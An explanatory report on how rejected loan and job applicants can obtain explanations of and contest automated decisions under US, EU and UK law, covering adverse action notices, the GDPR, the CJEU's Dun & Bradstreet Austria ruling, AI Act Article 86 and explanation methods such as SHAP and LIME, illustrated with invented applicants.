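# Contesting automated decisions in hiring and lending: explanations, appeals, complaints and lawsuits

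## What it means to be told why, and what it means to be able to contest

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a software score or ranking largely determines. Banks use scores to decide whom to lend to, and employers use ranking software to decide which applications a recruiter will read. A rejected person may have recourse, meaning a way to have the decision reviewed or corrected, or to get compensation for it. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, recourse consists of separate legal rights, and having one does not guarantee the others. For example, a lender can be required to give an applicant its reasons without being required to reconsider its decision, and an employer can offer a review to applicants who never learn that software ranked them.

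Two invented applicants, Ruth and Owen, show where the pieces fit.

### From data to refusal

Ruth applies to her bank for a car loan. Companies that have lent to her before send records of her balances and payments to credit bureaus, the three largest of which in the US are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders report voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024), and some report every payment while others report only late ones. The bureau, which is the data supplier in Ruth's case, compiles the records into a credit report and sells it. Under US law, this is a consumer report, meaning information about a person that a reporting agency supplies for decisions on credit, jobs, insurance or housing.

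The developer, the organisation that builds or sells the decision system, is a scoring firm such as FICO. Its model turns the report into a credit score, a three-digit number that predicts how likely Ruth is to repay on time. She has more than one score. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance, warns that the score a person obtains may differ from the one a business uses. The Congressional Research Service adds that applicants usually cannot see the score the lender used until the lender releases it.

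Ruth's bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It chooses the model (or has its own staff build one) and sets the cut-off, the score below which it refuses a loan. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the US deposit insurer's manual with text dating from 2007, ties the cut-off to how much risk each bank is willing to take. Suppose Ruth scores 664 and her bank's cut-off is 680. A bank with a cut-off of 650 would have lent to her with the same score, so the refusal is her bank's decision, even though other companies produced the file and the score.

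Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this kind of rule in a form that shows where it can go wrong. In the rule, x̃ is the facts on file, p̂(x̃) is the probability of repayment that the model estimates from those facts, and τ is the threshold. The bank lends if p̂(x̃) > τ and otherwise refuses. (A credit score ranks people by risk and is not itself a probability, but a lender can apply a cut-off to it in the same way.) The facts on file can differ from the true facts, and the estimate can differ from the true probability. Even with true facts and a perfect estimate, some people below the threshold would have repaid, and the bank accepts that it will refuse them when it picks τ.

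A credit file can mislead without containing a false entry. Suppose Ruth owes $1,800 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit, so she is using 36% of her available credit. The FDIC explains that if the card company does not report the limit, the scoring model might use the highest balance she has ever had on the card instead. If that balance was $2,000, she would appear to be using 90% of her credit, and her score may drop.

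Owen applies through a job site to be a warehouse supervisor. He supplies most of the data himself in his CV, which the job site stores and passes on. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens next into five stages. Software extracts structured facts from the CV (parsing), converts them into lists of numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores the match, and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A human recruiter then chooses from the shortlist.

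A system may also filter applicants before it ranks them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) distinguishes filtering, which removes everyone who lacks a hard requirement such as permission to work or a minimum credential, from ranking, which puts the rest in order. Other systems start from a test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines one in which applicants play assessment games on a platform run by the vendor pymetrics. A model turns their play into a score between 0 and 1, and the resulting recommendation helps the employer decide whom to reject.

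Suppose 400 people apply for the job Owen wants, the recruiter reads the top 40, and Owen is ranked 57th. Nobody opens his application, so the ranking determines the outcome even though a human formally makes the decision. This is why the definition of an automated decision has to cover more than software that acts alone. Unlike Ruth's cut-off, Owen's is a position in a ranking, so the same CV might have got through in a week with weaker competition.

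The employer is the deployer here and the software vendor is the developer, though the vendor may have built its product on a third company's language model. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe how this division of labour makes responsibility harder to assign. Employers cannot inspect the algorithms they buy, and vendors see little of how their tools behave once employers start using them. A CV parser that shows no bias on its own can still contribute to discrimination in combination with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. If Owen asks the employer what happened, the employer may not know.

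### Reasons, advice and reversal

Ruth may want to know why the bank refused her, what she could change before she applies again, or how to get the refusal overturned. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) distinguishes these three aims that an explanation could serve for the person who receives it.

An explanation is the decision-maker's account of why it made a decision. The bank might write that Ruth's card balances are too high for her credit limits. Or it might give a counterfactual explanation by stating which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have said yes at £45,000.

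Machine-learning researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for the study of what a rejected person can do to get a better decision next time. The name can mislead a lawyer, because recourse in this sense doesn't involve anyone reviewing the original decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with a woman who is refused a mortgage and has two questions, why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan in future. Neither question is about whether the bank should have refused her. One definition of recourse in the survey refers to getting the desired outcome "from a fixed model".

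Good advice is still hard to give. A profile that would have succeeded doesn't show an applicant how to reach it, since changing one part can change others. If Ruth moves to a better-paid job to raise her income, she also resets her time with her current employer, which some lenders score too. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) recounts that later researchers therefore asked for steps a person could actually follow, rather than only a successful profile close to the applicant's own.

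People contest a past decision when they challenge it as wrong or unlawful, seeking to have it changed or to be compensated. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this from algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, because recourse assumes that the refusal was valid, while a person who contests it holds that it may be a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that such advice presumes cooperation. Contestation is adversarial, because a bank or an employer may well prefer that nobody finds its errors.

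The same explanation can serve as advice or as grounds for a complaint, depending on the facts. Suppose the employer tells Owen that he would have made the shortlist with a forklift licence. If he has no licence, this is advice, and he can act on it by getting one. If he listed a licence on his CV and the parser missed it, he has the beginnings of a complaint. Often, though, the two purposes call for different facts. Huang and Grote point out that advice has to concern things a person can change, whereas the features a decision-maker must not use, such as age or race, tend to be ones a person cannot easily change. If Owen learns that he would have got an interview had he been three years younger, the information is worthless as advice but could be the best evidence he ever gets.

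### The six steps from refusal to remedy

To contest a decision effectively, a person has to know that software played a part, get reasons, get evidence, find a forum, have that forum apply standards, and obtain a remedy. This list adapts the five types of contestation failure in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) and adds knowledge of the software as a first step. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to such a procedure, modeled on due process, the legal principle that people should have notice and a fair hearing when an authority decides about them. They want this right alongside rules that govern systems as a whole, which had been the main concern of US proposals.

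Owen may never contest his rejection because he may not know that software played a part in it. Sharma and Molamohammadi report from earlier research that some job applicants do not know that any automation is involved. If Owen is one of them, he reads the email thanking him for his interest and assumes that a recruiter read his CV and preferred another candidate. He then has no reason to use whatever rights the law gives him over automated decisions.

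If Ruth knows about the score but gets no reasons, she can order her credit report and check every line, but she won't know which entry matters or whether the problem is in the report at all. It could be her income, for example, which the report doesn't include.

If the bank gives Ruth reasons but no evidence, she can understand its explanation but cannot test it. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should sway a decision-maker that takes its own principles seriously. The first is an error in the person's file. The second is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. If half of those models would have approved Ruth, her refusal depended a good deal on which model the bank chose. The third is a fact outside the model that outweighs its prediction, such as a long hospital stay that caused Ruth's missed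 payments and that the model has no field for. Ruth knows about her hospital stay and can check her own report for errors, but she cannot show multiplicity without access to the data and the models.

Owen has less information. In the interview system that *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) models, the recruiter sees a score for each question, but the candidate sees only the total.

A forum is a person or body with the power to change the outcome. It can be a regulator, a court, or someone inside the company who conducts a human review, which means that a person with the authority and information to change the decision reconsiders it. Without a forum, Ruth may have proof of her real card limit but nobody to show it to except a customer-service desk that cannot reopen her application.

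The forum also needs standards, meaning rules it must follow when it decides. Suppose a recruiter agrees to look at Owen's file again and sees that the parser missed his licence. Without a rule for what she must do next, the hearing is only a favour. She may run the ranking again or tell him that the shortlist is closed, and he has no grounds to object. Huang and Grote separate evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and an applicant needs to know both thresholds.

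Even a person who wins may get only an acknowledgement. The credit bureau may correct Ruth's file while the bank, which may have broken no rule, lets its refusal stand. She then has a better chance next time, but good advice would have helped her about as much. By the time anyone agrees that Owen belonged on the shortlist, someone else is doing the job, and money may be the only remedy left.

The steps do not always come in this order. A claimant in court can often make the other side hand over documents, in which case they have a forum before they have the evidence. A regulator can also investigate a lender before any applicant has noticed a problem.

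### Who enforces, and under what kind of law

A regulator is a public body that supervises an industry or a field of law. It may write detailed rules, inspect companies and punish breaches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFPB can write and enforce rules for all US credit bureaus and examine the larger ones. In EU countries, data protection authorities enforce data protection law. Complaining to a regulator costs the applicant little, but the regulator usually has some choice over how far to pursue the complaint. If it fines the bank, the money goes to the state, which does not get Ruth her car.

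Some laws give a harmed applicant a private right of action, which is a right to sue without waiting for a public enforcer to act. If a law doesn't include this right, the applicant depends on the enforcer's priorities and budget, even when the breach is clear.

A lawsuit over one denied car loan can easily cost more than the claim is worth. A class action spreads the cost by letting one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In a US class action for damages, members are generally included unless they opt out. In a US collective action, which exists for certain employment claims such as age discrimination, each person has to opt in.

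Suing as a group also helps with proof, since unequal treatment may show only across many cases. Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unjustified unequal effect on groups, without proof of intent. EU and UK law have a similar concept, indirect discrimination. The idea suits software, which has no intentions to prove, but whether a claimant can rely on it depends on the statute. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe the four-fifths rule, the usual US yardstick in employment. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, that counts as adverse impact, and the employer has to show that the procedure is related to the job. For example, if a ranking tool shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, which is below the threshold. This is evidence about the practice as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether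 any particular woman would have made a fair shortlist.

Which of these tools an applicant has depends heavily on where she lives. An EU regulation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. An EU directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own legislation, so the details of a right can differ between France and Poland, and a late or poorly drafted national law can leave a gap. The UK, no longer in the EU, has its own version of the GDPR. US federal statutes apply nationwide, and a state can add rights within its own territory unless federal law overrides them. Two applicants ranked by the same software for the same employer can therefore have different rights if they live in different states.

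## What lenders and employers must tell a rejected applicant

In the United States, a lender must tell a rejected applicant why it refused the loan. An employer usually has no such duty, and a rejected job applicant may never find out that software ranked their application. EU law treats lenders and employers much more alike, but what they must explain depends on how much of the decision they left to software.

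### The notice a US lender has to send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules under it. A lender that rejects an application must send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for members of the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the required contents. The lender must state in writing what action it took, its name and address, the law's ban on discrimination, and the federal agency that oversees its compliance. It must also either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to answer (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

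The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The bank can't just write that Ruth fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB advises in its official commentary that more than four are unlikely to help. The bank must describe the factors it actually considered or scored, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor bears on whether Ruth will repay. The CFPB takes both of these points from the commentary in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a policy statement for the agencies that enforce the law.

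The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on consumer reports, requires a separate notice whenever a report counted against the applicant. This notice alerts her that negative information was behind the decision, while the ECOA notice explains the decision itself, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. The lender must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can dispute errors and has 60 days to request a free copy. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Listing those factors does not satisfy the ECOA's requirement to give reasons. If the bank had refused Ruth because her income was too low, the score factors would not mention it, since her credit report does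 not contain her income.

The CFPB publishes sample forms that cover both laws, so a lender can send one letter. Ruth's might read as follows, with contact details left out:

> Example Bank (address)
> March 3, 2026
>
> Dear Ruth,
>
> Thank you for applying for a car loan on February 12, 2026. We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Your credit card balances are too high compared with your credit limits.
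> - You made late payments on a credit account.
>
> We based our decision partly on a credit report from Example Credit Bureau (address, toll-free number). The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You can get a free copy of your report from the bureau if you ask within 60 days of receiving this letter. If anything in the report is inaccurate or incomplete, you have the right to dispute it with the bureau.
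>
> We also used a credit score from the same bureau. On February 13, 2026, your score was 664, on a scale from 300 to 850. The key factors that lowered it were high card balances compared with credit limits, late payments, and several recent applications for credit.
>
> The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, or age (if the applicant can legally enter into a contract). Lenders also may not discriminate because an applicant receives income from public assistance, or has in good faith used a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (address) oversees our compliance with this law.

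The letter tells Ruth a good deal, but she cannot see from it that the model scored her as using 90% of her credit when the true figure was 36%. The bank accurately described what the model scored, but the score used the wrong figure because the card company never reported her limit. To find the error, she would have to order the report and notice that her limit is missing. The bank also doesn't have to tell her that its cut-off was 680, and neither law requires it to look at her application again.

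### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal whatever technology they use. This duty applies even when a model is so complicated that the lender's own staff cannot tell which factors led to the refusal. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Latest CFPB Circular Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Credit Decisions* (2023), a law firm's memo, explains that a lender therefore cannot use a "black box" model if the model prevents it from identifying its reasons accurately.

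The 2023 circular dealt with lenders that can identify the reason for a decision but give a vague one instead. The sample forms contain a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB warned lenders not to choose the closest one when the true reason is not on the list. If an algorithm rejects someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts her income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to say more than "purchasing history", such as the kind of shop or what he bought there. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers had shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

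Neither circular is in effect today. The CFPB (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and its running list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, still includes them. The NCLC, a consumer law centre, counted 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of them. The bureau mainly cited a general policy of not issuing guidance.

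The withdrawal left the legal duty largely unchanged. The bureau had written in the circulars that they imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the ECOA and Regulation B, and the ban on ticking the closest box is in the appendix to Regulation B that contains the sample forms. Lenders lost a clear statement, with examples, of how the main federal regulator would apply these rules to AI. Lawyers for borrowers can still cite the circulars' reasoning in court, as the NCLC (2025) advises, though a judge is free to ignore it. A lender that cannot explain its model is still breaking the law, but it probably has less reason to fear action by the CFPB.

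### Why a US job applicant may hear nothing

No general federal law requires an American employer to tell rejected applicants why it rejected them. The ECOA binds only creditors, and the FCRA applies to employers only if they used a consumer report. If an employer orders a background check on Owen from a reporting agency and rejects him because of a conviction in it, the employer must tell him that the report counted against him and which agency supplied it, but not which entry mattered. If the employer instead runs ranking software on the CV Owen sent in himself, it will usually argue that it used no consumer report and therefore has no duty to notify him.

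Whether a vendor's score can itself be a consumer report is disputed. In a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in employment, the CFPB said that employers who obtain such scores from outside companies may have to follow the FCRA. It withdrew this circular on the same day as the two on lending. New York City requires some notice of hiring tools, and new rules in Colorado and California begin in January 2027. In most of the country, though, Owen depends on what the employer chooses to tell him.

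Discrimination law forbids the employer to reject Owen because of his race or his age (if he is 40 or older), but it does not require the employer to volunteer a reason, so he may have a good claim without knowing it. Applicants in his position are hard to count, because a survey can only record what applicants know.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, as with Owen's CV, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as with Ruth's credit file. Under both, the controller must tell people, unprompted, that it makes automated decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. This information tends to be general because the controller often has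 to provide it before making a decision.

Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information about her own case and a copy of her data, and the controller normally has one month to reply. Because she can ask after a refusal, Article 15 matters most to someone who wants to contest the decision.

The duty to explain the logic is firm only for decisions under Article 22, which are those that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. If a recruiter chose from the shortlist, Owen's employer can argue that a human made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, narrowed this loophole in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment by extending Article 22 to certain preparatory decisions, such as a credit score on which a lender relies heavily.

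For years, lawyers also disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation but doesn't create rights by itself.

### The phone contract that reached the Court of Justice

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that argument. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in an Austrian court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019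 that court ruled that CK could not work out from this how the company had arrived at her score.

CK now had a final ruling in her favor but still no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, even though it had added nothing since it lost. CK sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

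The information the company gave CK showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Because of this discrepancy, the court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" is and whether CK had to be able to verify it.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. Article 22 lets them express their view of such a decision and contest it, and the court reasoned that they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company therefore had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data to reach its result. The explanation had to be concise, in plain language, and clear about which of her data the company had used. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from this duty.

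The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company had sent CK an equation with forty weighted terms, she would have had nearly all the information and still not have known why she couldn't get a phone contract. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept something closer to a counterfactual explanation, in which the company tells CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

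The CJEU ruled that CK can verify her data by getting a copy of it, including the credit profile the company generated about her. If that profile differs from the result the company reported to her, the company must also explain the logic it used to reach the actual profile.

The company could not simply refuse by citing trade secrecy either. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the applicant may see all of it or only part. An Austrian statute had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that this conflicts with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

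The ruling binds courts throughout the EU. UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it, although the UK's version of the GDPR contains largely similar disclosure duties.

### A procedural sedative?

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the judgment could leave applicants calmer but no better able to contest decisions. The company writes the explanation and has an interest in not exposing its own mistakes. By treating the formula as too technical, the CJEU deprived outsiders of the material needed to test the company's account. Even an honest company can mislead, because the methods for explaining complex models sometimes produce contradictory explanations of the same model. Metikoš also cites research on procedural justice, which finds that people value a considerate procedure whether or not it affects the outcome. A well-written explanation could therefore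 satisfy someone who has good reason to complain. Metikoš prefers using simple models for high-stakes decisions, since people can follow those directly.

The CJEU required the company to explain what it "actually applied", so a false explanation breaches the GDPR. The critique goes too far when it summarises the law as a right to an explanation, but not to an accurate one. The court ruled that a formula is not enough, but it did not rule that applicants may never see one.

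But the practical worry is sound, as CK's case shows. She had an unusually clear warning that something was wrong, because her very good credit rating did not fit with a refusal over €10 a month. If the company had sent her a false explanation that fit the refusal, she would have had no such warning.

Metikoš also predicts that companies will use the trade-secret procedure to delay, because data protection authorities already have more work than they can handle. The column gives no figures for this, but CK's case was slow. More than five years passed between CK's final victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's answer in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for anywhere near that long. However, part of that time was spent waiting for the *SCHUFA* judgment, and later applicants will not have to litigate the same questions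 of principle.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when software did not decide alone. The text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, places the duty on the deployer, so Owen would ask the employer, not the software vendor. The employer must give him a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. He could then learn that software ranked him 57th and that the recruiter read only the top 40.

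The Article 86 right applies only if the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right does. On that reading, Ruth would use the GDPR if software alone refused her, and Article 86 would mainly help people like Owen, whose rejection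 involved a human. A commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect, partly for this reason.

A vendor may also try to keep its product out of the high-risk category. *AI Act*, a law firm's overview (Kowalski, 2026), describes an exemption for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Vendors assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the vendor of a CV parser might claim the exemption. However, systems that profile people do not qualify, and the Commission's draft guidelines treat several systems that jointly influence a decision as one. A parser that feeds a ranking model would therefore be hard to exempt.

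Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation. BEUC wants guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked and would have to give prompt reasons for any refusal. It also wants explanations detailed enough to support a complaint to the national authority that enforces the Act, since a person who cannot tell whether anyone broke the rules has little basis for one.

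### Whether Article 86 already has effect

In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and 2 August 2026 remains the general start date, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since that day.

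This right probably doesn't help Owen in practice yet. It covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk (Chapter III, Section 1) does not apply until December 2027. An employer can therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before then. Owen could reply that Annex III already lists hiring software. He could add that the European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and that an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell him what its software did.

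The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems already on the market before the new date in December 2027, the Act applies to operators, a term that includes deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every hiring system in use today falls into this group. The rule exempts operators from the whole regulation and makes no exception for Article 86. Owen could still argue that the legislators had product requirements in mind, because the explanatory text for this rule discusses certification and further sales, not the rights of rejected applicants. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers' older systems have no such deadline. If Owen's employer bought its ranking software in 2025 and the design never changes significantly, he may have no right to an explanation under Article 86 even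 in 2028.

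## What an explanation can and cannot show about a decision

An applicant who gets an explanation under any of these laws learns how a model treated the data on file, but not necessarily whether the data were accurate or whether the model assessed her correctly.

### A true explanation of a mistaken refusal

Leila, a third invented applicant, asks for a loan from a lender with a simple scorecard. Every applicant starts with 700 points, loses points for signs of risk, and needs 600 to get a loan. According to her file, she uses 80% of her available credit (her credit utilisation), has a short credit history, and has recently applied for credit elsewhere (lenders call these applications inquiries).

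| | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 700 |
| Credit utilisation of 80% | −60 |
| Short credit history | −35 |
| Recent inquiries | −20 |
| Leila's score | 585 |

The lender writes its reasons by ranking the factors by how many points each took off Leila's score: utilisation, then short history, then inquiries. It finds a counterfactual by looking for a change that would raise her score to 600. The scorecard deducts 60 points for utilisation above 50% and 40 points for utilisation between 30% and 50%. Leila would have scored 605 with utilisation at 50%, so the lender can truthfully tell her that she would then have got the loan.

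Her utilisation was actually 50%. She owed $4,000 on a card whose limit had risen from $5,000 to $8,000, and the card company had not yet reported the new limit. As in Ruth's case, the lender described its model correctly, but the model had used a wrong figure. The counterfactual could alert her to the error if she knows her own utilisation and compares the two numbers, but she could just as easily read it as advice to pay down her card. The lender could instead have told her, equally truthfully, that she would also have scored 605 without the recent inquiries, which would have given her no reason to think about her card.

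The order of the reasons also depends on a choice by the lender. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the official commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods and requires neither. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the pass mark, or among all applicants. Suppose people who barely pass lose an average of 35 points for utilisation, 45 for history and 15 for inquiries. Leila loses 25 more points than they do for utilisation and 5 more for inquiries, but fewer for history, so her short history is not listed as a reason. If the average applicant loses 25, 10 and 15 points on the same factors, Leila loses 35, 25 and 5 more, and her short history becomes the second reason. Shanklin and colleagues favour a benchmark near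 the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her.

Leila's scorecard deducts a fixed number of points for each factor. In a machine-learning model the factors can interact, so the lender needs a rule for dividing up their joint effect. One popular family of methods, including SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. In the version that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for adverse action notices, the lender starts from an approved reference profile and switches the factors one by one to the applicant's values. Each factor's contribution is its average effect across all possible orders in which the factors could be switched.

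Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which splitting a joint effect evenly between factors would keep an error off the notice. A short history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. The utilisation figure is wrong, and correcting it would have removed the whole 4, but the applicant has no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone, because that rule fails too. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing, so the lender would list neither.

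### How the standard methods work

Several methods can explain a model that is too complicated to read. They feed it altered versions of the application and record how its output changes.

A counterfactual search looks for the altered application that is closest to the real one and gets the opposite decision. This requires a measure of distance, so someone has to decide, for example, how many percentage points of credit utilisation count as much as one credit inquiry.

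LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many applications similar to the real one, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula with one weight per feature to the results. For Leila, the weight on utilisation would show that higher utilisation hurts her, but not that the decision changes at 50%, because a straight line has no step like the one in the scorecard.

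The Anchors method searches for a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. If a similar application meets them, the model almost always makes the same decision, whatever the other features are. Leila's anchor would be utilisation above 50%, a short history and recent inquiries. A refusal requires all three, because with only two she would still have at least 605 points.

The output of methods such as LIME and SHAP is often poor advice. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on public lending data, used these methods to list the four most important features for each refused applicant, and checked whether changing any one of them would have led to approval. For a simple model trained on data from FICO, 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no such feature. This is partly because 22.2% of the refused applicants had no possible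 route to approval and another 36.8% needed to change several features at once. But among the 41% whom a single change would have helped, SHAP listed a useful feature for little more than half, and LIME for fewer than one in five.

These figures say less about contestation, since a feature that Leila cannot change may still be the true reason for her refusal.

### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a person would have to show before a lender ought to reverse its decision. They distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

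- The normatively correct decision is the one that fits what the lender ultimately cares about, which is whether this person will repay. If y is 1 for someone who will repay and 0 for someone who won't, the correct decision is simply y. Nobody knows y when the application arrives.
- The epistemically correct decision is the best one available given the person's true features, x. The lender approves if p(x) > τ, where p is the true probability that people with those features repay and τ is the threshold it has chosen.
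- The actual decision follows the rule already given for Ruth's bank, p̂(x̃) > τ, which relies on the features on file and the model's estimate.

"Normatively correct" here means correct by the lender's own aim, not morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside the objection that the aim or the threshold is unjust. This helps in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own principles.

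By comparing these decisions, they get four levels at which someone can fault a decision, with the strongest grounds at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether this person would repay | Neglected overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what this person's true features warrant | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
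| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly on some application close to this one | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some application close to this one | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The intuitions in the lower two rows are rules of thumb, for example that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision or that a higher income should not hurt an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues found a conflict with such intuitions in a model they trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, although asking for more should not turn a refusal into an approval. Cheon and colleagues found a similar conflict in a more sophisticated model, where a person using 99% of her credit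 would get approval if she cut this to 66% but not if she cut it to 55%.

The refusal may still have been right, as Freiesleben and colleagues show with a made-up model that has a single feature, x, running from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals x and the threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people with x above 0.5. But the model's estimate, p̂, rises to a peak in the middle and then falls (p̂ = 2x below 0.5, and 2 − 2x above it), so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

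An applicant whose real chance of repaying a loan is 20% is refused, and learns that the model would have approved someone whose chance is 26%. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. She is right, but both should be refused because neither is likely to repay. The model's mistake is that it would approve the other person.

LIME fails in a similar way. Its explanation for an applicant at 0.6 has a higher x counting against them, which is the wrong direction. The model's estimates around 0.6 are indeed wrong, but it correctly approves everyone near that point. An anchor for an applicant at 0.55 would be the rule that the model approves everyone from just above 0.25 to just below 0.75. This rule is unsound because the lender should refuse people below 0.5. Even so, the applicant at 0.55 deserved approval.

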